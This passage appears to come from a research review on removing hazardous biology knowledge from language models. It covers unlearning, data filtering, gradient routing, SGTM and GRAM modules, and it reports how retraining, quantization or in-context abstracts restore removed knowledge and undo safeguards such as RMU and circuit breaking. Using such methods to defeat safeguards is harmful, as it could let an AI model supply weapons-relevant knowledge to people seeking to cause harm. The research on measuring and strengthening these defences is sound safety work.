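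But training the unlearned models on only the pictures they were meant to keep raised their accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%. The same training left the model that had never seen the forgotten pictures at about 50% on them. The forgotten pictures must therefore have left traces in the unlearned models' weights. Training on other material doesn't always restore what was removed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fifty steps of training on background text left the probability of the removed secret below 0.3%.

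The methods that moved the weights least were generally the most vulnerable to relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried weight-space regularisation, which pushes the weights away from their original values during unlearning. They also tried adding random noise to every weight, then repairing the damage with the retain set. Both methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones, but the most resistant methods also did the most collateral damage, with the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

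Small changes to the weights can also disappear when developers compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) estimates that unlearning typically changes each weight in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by about 0.000001. The permitted values are at least 0.00084 apart for typical weights, so only about one weight in 800 would round to a different value.

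Models that had lost a meaningful amount of hazardous biology knowledge regained about five to seven percentage points of accuracy when compressed to four bits per weight. The effects of other methods survived compression, but those methods had lowered hazardous scores by only 1.6 points on average. Sadhu and colleagues concentrated the changes in ten feed-forward layers and enlarged those that rounding would have erased. Compression then lowered the hazardous score by another four points, and MMLU stayed within three points of the original.

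An ability that stays removed when a model is compressed may still return with further training. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers did not regain the forgotten pictures when compressed, but many regained nearly all of those pictures when retrained.

### Recovery after ablation

Even after ablation, retraining can restore an ability by moving the function to other neurons. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find names in text, then disabled the half of each model's neurons most strongly associated with place names. The score of one of the models, DistilBERT, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 means no missed or false detections. After two passes of retraining through the training data, it was back to 0.915.

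After retraining, the concept had moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that already responded to similar concepts. This resembles degeneracy in the brain, where different structures can perform the same function. But the retraining used the original task, so the model may have learned the concept again rather than recovered it.

The lesion may also have missed the neurons most important to the task, which are not always the ones that respond most to the concept. In another model, DistilGPT2, disabling the neurons associated with place names lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

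*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tested whether repeated removal would eventually eliminate deception from a language model with 82 million parameters. Deception here meant only producing a false statement on request. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko removed up to 50 features that were more active on false statements than on true ones, then retrained the model on false statements. Deception dropped sharply after every removal and returned after every retraining. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles.

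Kapelko interprets this as evidence that deception is spread throughout the model and entangled with its general language ability. The experiment can't establish that, because Kapelko retrained the model on the same behaviour that had been removed and made no comparison with random ablations. Most of the rise in perplexity also occurred during retraining, so training on a narrow set of false statements might have caused it. The result does show that repeated ablation gave no lasting protection against this kind of retraining.

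### Rebuilding knowledge by reasoning

A model might also work out removed knowledge again without retraining. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. They then gave the models programming problems that required the unlearned algorithm, and let them run code and revise failed attempts.

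Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms, mostly simpler ones, were each recovered by at least one model, and no model recovered the other nine. Step-by-step hints raised the largest model's average success rate from 35.2% to 73.2%. The hints may have supplied missing ideas or restored access to knowledge that was only suppressed, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their unlearning did not guarantee complete removal. These models are small by current standards, so today's most capable models could probably recover more.

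The risk that a removed ability comes back depends on the kind of knowledge involved. A good enough reasoner can derive an algorithm from the problem it solves, but can't derive the year an organization was founded. Unlearning may therefore last longer for arbitrary experimental facts about viruses than for methods a model could work out from general biology.

### Why shared machinery makes relearning cheap

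In the earlier example of two tasks that share 95 parts, a model would have to rebuild only five parts to relearn the hazardous task. Even after perfect removal, it would therefore have less to learn than a model that knew no biology.

Siddiqui and colleagues retrained classifiers on some of the pictures that had been forgotten. When all the forgotten pictures were of aeroplanes, this helped even a model that had never seen any of them to recognise the others. It did not help when the pictures came from every category. This suggests that related material can share structure that makes it easier to learn, even when no hidden knowledge remains.

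When a model quickly relearns hazardous knowledge after unlearning, there can be two causes. The unlearning method may have left traces of that knowledge, which a better method could remove. Or the model's benign knowledge may make the hazardous knowledge easy to learn, which no method could prevent without harming the benign knowledge. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one trained on ordinary biology but never on the hazardous material. If both learn the material equally fast, the removal has worked as well as it can, but retraining may still restore the hazardous knowledge quickly.

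### Where the comparison with patients fails

People with brain damage continue to learn from everyday life, so a lost ability can return without deliberate training. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. If users can only send it questions, the model won't regain hazardous knowledge by answering them, so in this respect its deficit is more stable than a patient's.

The deficit is much less stable if someone else has the weights, because they can copy the model, retrain each copy differently, discard the failures and edit connections directly. A therapist can do none of this with a stroke patient, so recovery rates after a stroke are weak evidence of how long unlearning will last. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly says that suppressing a model's answers can protect against people who send it ordinary prompts, but that only true forgetting would protect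 against everyone, including people who have the weights.

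## Training methods that separate knowledge on purpose

Unlearning starts with a finished model, whose hazardous knowledge may be stored almost anywhere. Developers who train their own models can act earlier, either by leaving hazardous text out of the training data or by making the model store what it learns from that text in weights they can delete later. The second approach creates a module on purpose, so it could work even if brains and ordinary language models had no modules.

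### Leaving hazardous text out

Data filtering removes text about a hazardous subject before training begins. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. The models kept their beneficial capabilities. The margin by which they beat random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by about a third, so most of the harmful capability measured by the test remained.

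In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) obtained a stronger effect. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. To find text related to biological threats, they searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Their strong filter discarded every document the blocklist flagged, including 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. Their weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it kept flagged documents that a classifier rated harmless.

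The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions in a fill-in-the-blank format. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text.

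O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 training steps is a lot, since anyone who can run 100 can easily run thousands more. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good text to train on than running the extra steps.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats. The filtered models answered these questions well when the prompt included the abstract, and a model with a web search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from answering well with the abstract, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to read a virology paper and reason about it, which a model can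 learn from other text and which vaccine researchers also need.

The effect of filtering on benign biology is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues scored MMLU's biology subjects separately from the rest of the exam and describe filtering's effects on general performance as minor. But they pooled virology with medical genetics and other biology subjects, so they could have missed a drop in virology scores alone.

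Filters also make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Discarding everything it flagged would therefore remove more harmless documents than hazardous ones, and reducing the false alarms would let more hazardous documents through. Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, so if a vaccine laboratory needs the missing virology, the developer has to train another model.

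### Reserving part of the network

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets developers keep the hazardous text and control which weights it changes. In ordinary training, the program adjusts every weight according to its gradient, a measure of how a small change to that weight would affect the prediction. With gradient routing, the program blocks some of these adjustments, depending on what the text is about.

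The post *Gradient routing* calls the original procedure "Expand, Route, Ablate". The developer adds new parts to a network, directs the learning from unwanted text into them, and removes them after training. In an experiment with short stories, the procedure removed more than data filtering did when only some of the unwanted stories were labeled. The advantage remained after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting the wanted text.

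Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each of the model's 16 blocks. They then treated three kinds of text differently, both when the model made a prediction (the forward pass) and when the program worked out how to change the weights (the backward pass):

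| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | Normal | Gradients for the ordinary weights set to zero | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Ordinary weights only |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | Normal | Normal | All weights |

An article about cell division can therefore change only the reserved weights, although the model uses all its weights to predict the text. An article from the 10% sample, such as one about the Roman Empire, trains the rest of the model to predict text without the reserved weights. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero, ablating parts whose location they already knew.

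The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations instead of the weights. This disrupted training by changing the gradients that reached other parts of the network. It also let some of the unwanted text affect weights that remained after the ablation.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. Whenever the researchers detected unintended behaviour, they blocked the update to the weights they meant to keep and doubled the update to the removable weights, so that the overall training pressure on the model stayed the same.

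### How the reserved weights absorb unlabelled text

A Wikipedia article about the history of an epidemic may contain a good deal of biology without having a biology label, and training on it can change every weight in the model (third row of the table). In practice, most of the biology in such articles still ends up in the reserved weights, an effect called absorption. Training on labelled articles first stores some biology in those weights. When the model is then trained on an unlabelled passage about biology, it already relies on the reserved weights to predict the text, so the gradients mostly adjust those weights again.

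Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in smaller models that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and calculated

leakage = Spanish tokens that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM training data

In one case, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the ablation, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

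The gradients supported this explanation. When Shilov and colleagues gave a trained model Spanish text without masking, the gradients, relative to the size of the weights, were larger for the reserved weights than for the ordinary ones. With English text, they were larger for the ordinary weights.

Spanish is an easy case because its vocabulary identifies it immediately. Shilov and colleagues also randomly chose which Spanish stories to leave unlabelled. Real classifiers are more likely to miss hazardous text that resembles harmless text, and the reserved weights may absorb such text less well.

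### Relearning, and the cost to related subjects

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtering on Wikipedia by converting each model's loss into the amount of computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A 38% penalty means that an ordinary model could do equally well with 38% less computation. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

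| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because the computation saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. The differences in the first column are larger than they look. A model with a 95% penalty is as good at biology as an ordinary model that has completed 5% of its training, and a model with a 99% penalty is as good as one that has completed 1%.

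SGTM removed the most biology, but it did much more damage to the related subjects than the weak filter did. Some of this damage was unavoidable, because articles about medicine contain biology. Shilov and colleagues consider SGTM's trade-off better than filtering's, because SGTM forgot more biology at any given level of performance on the related subjects. Even so, a 38% penalty on those subjects is substantial. Absorption may contribute, because weights that absorb unlabelled biology from a medical article could also absorb some of the medicine.

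The removal lasted far longer than RMU's. Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU. The filtered models, which had seen little biology, are a more informative comparison. The SGTM model relearned biology about as slowly as they did, which suggests that little usable biology knowledge remained in it. The 92 million tokens amount to about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training set.

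The SGTM model was slightly worse on general subjects, which might also have made it relearn slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by retraining filtered models from an earlier point in their training, when they were about as good at those subjects as the SGTM model. The SGTM model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but it recovered faster at the start. Shilov and colleagues think SGTM may have removed some of the biology only superficially.

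A developer could in principle give the public the ablated model and give approved researchers the same model with its reserved weights intact. In the main experiment, the intact model would have served those researchers poorly, because its penalty on biology was 85% even before the ablation. The biology articles had changed so few weights that the model never became good at the subject. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology text change some shared weights, the penalty was 30% before the ablation and 88% after it. This made the intact model better at biology, but the ablated model also kept more of its ability in the subject than in the main experiment.

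### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers have also used SGTM to test whether entanglement causes collateral damage. Earlier studies compared different forget sets or unlearning methods on the same model, so something other than entanglement could have explained the results. Wybitul and colleagues changed the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same.

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same size and design as Shilov's on the same Wikipedia articles. One model had only ordinary training. The other five used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training steps, or for all of them. The researchers did not ablate the reserved weights afterwards, because they wanted models that retained biology knowledge, separated to different degrees from their other knowledge.

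To check the separation, they gave each model passages on two subjects and recorded the activations in its final layer. They averaged these over each passage and scaled the result to a length of one, so that every passage became a point and every subject a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
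- The maximum mean discrepancy transforms the points so that subtler differences count, then measures the distance between the two averages.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

On all three measures, more SGTM training separated biology further from everything else. Most of the change occurred between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models fell into two groups, one more entangled than the other. Biology also moved away from the adjacent subjects, but only about two-thirds as far as from the retain set.

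Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) trains a model to predict biology worse and other text better by reducing

*L* = loss on the retain set − *λ* × weighted loss on the forget set

The weighting emphasises tokens that the model predicts confidently, and *λ* sets the strength of forgetting. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) combines training on the retain set with the weight-space regularisation that Siddiqui and colleagues found resistant to relearning. The third method is RMU. Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting.

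They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the model gave the correct next token roughly a third less probability than before. The cost was the rise in loss on other text:

| Method | Cost to the retain set in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
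| WDR | About 1.3 times as high | Higher, but with overlapping margins of error |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear order |

The WGA result is the strongest. The models fell into the same two groups as on the entanglement measures, and the benefit extended to adjacent subjects, even though none of the methods used those subjects in training. With WDR, the margins of error overlapped on the retain set too. WDR never uses the biology text, which might be why separating biology from other knowledge made less difference.

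RMU did so little damage to any of the models that its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the 20% model did as well as the less entangled group. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage to adjacent subjects was too small to detect an order among the models. This is the least satisfying part of the result for virology, because RMU has the best-known record on hazardous knowledge and the adjacent subjects matter most.

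Wybitul and colleagues caution that changing the training procedure may have altered properties of the models other than entanglement. Localisation may be one of them, since SGTM is designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a few weights. The unlearning methods were given no information about where those weights were, but they might still have benefited from the concentration. The experiment also used only one model at each level of SGTM training. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, and it suggests that the same unlearning method could do better on a model whose developers had prepared it for unlearning.

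### Facts that share a passage

Developers might also reduce entanglement by changing how the training text presents facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models invented facts about fictional people, such as an airline pilot's birthplace and the names of his children. They varied only the wording and arrangement of the facts, then tried to remove some of them.

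Wu and colleagues used two unlearning methods. One trained the model to make the unwanted facts less probable. The other trained a copy of the model intensively on those facts, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. They scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention on a scale where 0.5 means a model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate.

When each training passage contained one fact, the scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a passage combined several facts and only one was to be removed, nearly every score fell to about 0.5, which means unlearning was almost entirely unselective. Unlearning worked better when Wu and colleagues removed all the facts in a passage, or when each fact had its own sentence.

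Unwanted facts were also harder to remove if the model had learned them in three different wordings, and wanted facts survived better if it had learned them that way. Rewording both kinds of fact improved the results overall, perhaps because varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way.

The models learned these facts late in training, and Deeb and Roger's experiments with invented birthdays suggest that such facts can behave differently from facts learned at the start. If the finding does extend to a model's original training, harmful and benign knowledge of virology could be hard to separate, because a single paragraph in a research paper may explain both why a vaccine works and how a mutation could defeat it. A developer could rewrite such text to separate the two, but anyone who can identify the hazardous sentences in advance could also delete them.

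### Removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of feed-forward neurons for each sensitive subject to every block of a transformer. The output of the enlarged layer is

*h*_out = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*_in)

Here *h*_in is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the ordinary feed-forward layer, or core, and each of the other *E*ᵢ is the module for one subject. The switch *m*ᵢ is 1 when a module is on and 0 when it is off, and the core is always on. In GRAM, the labels on the training text determine which module is on, whereas a mixture-of-experts model learns which expert should process each token.

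When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both the core and the virology module. The module learns from all of this text, but the core learns from only some of it. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and the program sometimes also switches on a random module so that the core performs well with or without the modules.

Letting the core learn from more of the sensitive text involves a trade-off. When Roland and colleagues raised the share from none to all in models trained on children's stories, the models did better on the topics the researchers wanted to keep, but also on the topics they had switched off, because more of the knowledge was now in the core. In their main experiment on real text, the core learned from about half of the sensitive batches.

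### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the text. They recorded the ordinary model's loss on each subject throughout its training and fitted a curve, *L*(*s*), to the loss after *s* steps. If a model ends with a loss of ℓ and the ordinary model ends with a loss of ℓ₀, then

compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(ℓ) / *L*⁻¹(ℓ₀)

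The inverse function *L*⁻¹ gives the number of training steps the ordinary model took to reach a given loss. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology was 2.8 at step 12,000 and 2.5 at the end. If another model has a virology loss of 2.8 after its module is switched off, its compute ratio is 12,000 / 20,000, or 0.6.

This doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its virology. Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowledge of English and of scientific writing, which the model learns elsewhere. The best reference point is therefore a model that never trained on the subject. These are the average ratios for the children's stories, where Roland and colleagues treated four of 48 topics as sensitive:

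| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Models that had never been trained on a topic still reached 0.78 on it. GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. It removed less, and retraining restored nearly all of what it had removed.

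### Modules for virology and other sensitive subjects

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. It learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so switching off the virology module would remove knowledge of virology and not just familiarity with the format.

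When a module was switched off, the model predicted text on that module's subject about as badly as a model never trained on it, while its performance on general text stayed near the ordinary model's. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. In one sentence about a herpes virus, switching the module off mainly affected specialised terms such as "latency" and "viral", and barely affected the grammar.

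Roland and colleagues then retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeating the text up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this roughly as well as filtering did, and MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. The attack was small, using just over 1% as much text on each subject as the original training data contained. They expect a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

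Filtering needed five models, one for general text alone and one for each of the four sensitive subjects. GRAM trained a single model with four modules that can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. Virology performance stayed the same when all four modules were on, although the model had never been trained with that combination.

In a simpler method, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each sensitive subject. This matched GRAM when one adapter was on but worked less well when several were on together. Developers who need only one sensitive subject at a time may therefore not need gradient routing, provided that their labels are good.

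GRAM had its clearest advantage when many labels were missing. In a 400-million-parameter version of the experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. They treated the unlabelled text as general text for filtering and the adapters, but for GRAM they switched on every module and trained all the weights on it. After they removed the sensitive modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

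Absorption is the likely explanation, though Roland and colleagues did not test it directly. They also removed the labels at random, and they list non-random label errors among the questions they want to study next. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* includes tolerance of mislabelled data among its reasons to prefer routing, along with the freedom to offer different users different capabilities. The first reason depends on how well absorption works on the mistakes that real classifiers make.

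### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion. At every size, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects, and GRAM closely matched filtering. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large model also learns specialised facts found only in the sensitive text.

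Larger models also recovered less when Roland and colleagues retrained them on the removed subjects, but this trend is weaker evidence than it appears because every model was retrained on the same amount of text. That amount was more than 20% of the original text on each subject for the smallest model but only about 0.2% for the largest, so the retraining became much weaker relative to what the model had to relearn. The results at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters also each come from a single training run.

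Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though the compute ratio fell with size. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, so a developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger would need to measure that level directly.

### Limits on use

The GRAM experiments all measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task such as planning an experiment. The SGTM experiments have the same limitation, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues did use those questions, but answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from doing laboratory work.

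Roland and colleagues don't know how GRAM would interact with the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could weaken the separation by teaching the core to do what a module did before. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. But leading developers are increasingly adopting data filtering, according to Shilov and colleagues.

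Both SGTM and GRAM separate whole subjects. GRAM's virology module was trained on virology papers in general, so switching it off removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need along with knowledge that could help someone enhance a virus. Roland and colleagues deal with this by controlling access, giving vetted laboratories a model with the module on and the public one with it off. This is similar to Li and colleagues' proposal to give approved researchers the original model, but takes fewer resources.

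A developer could try to build a narrower module by labelling only text about enhancing viruses. The facts that enhancement shares with vaccine design would then have to go either into the core, where they could still be misused, or into the module, where they would be unavailable for vaccine work. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap substantially, and Anthropic considers this an open problem for filtering too.
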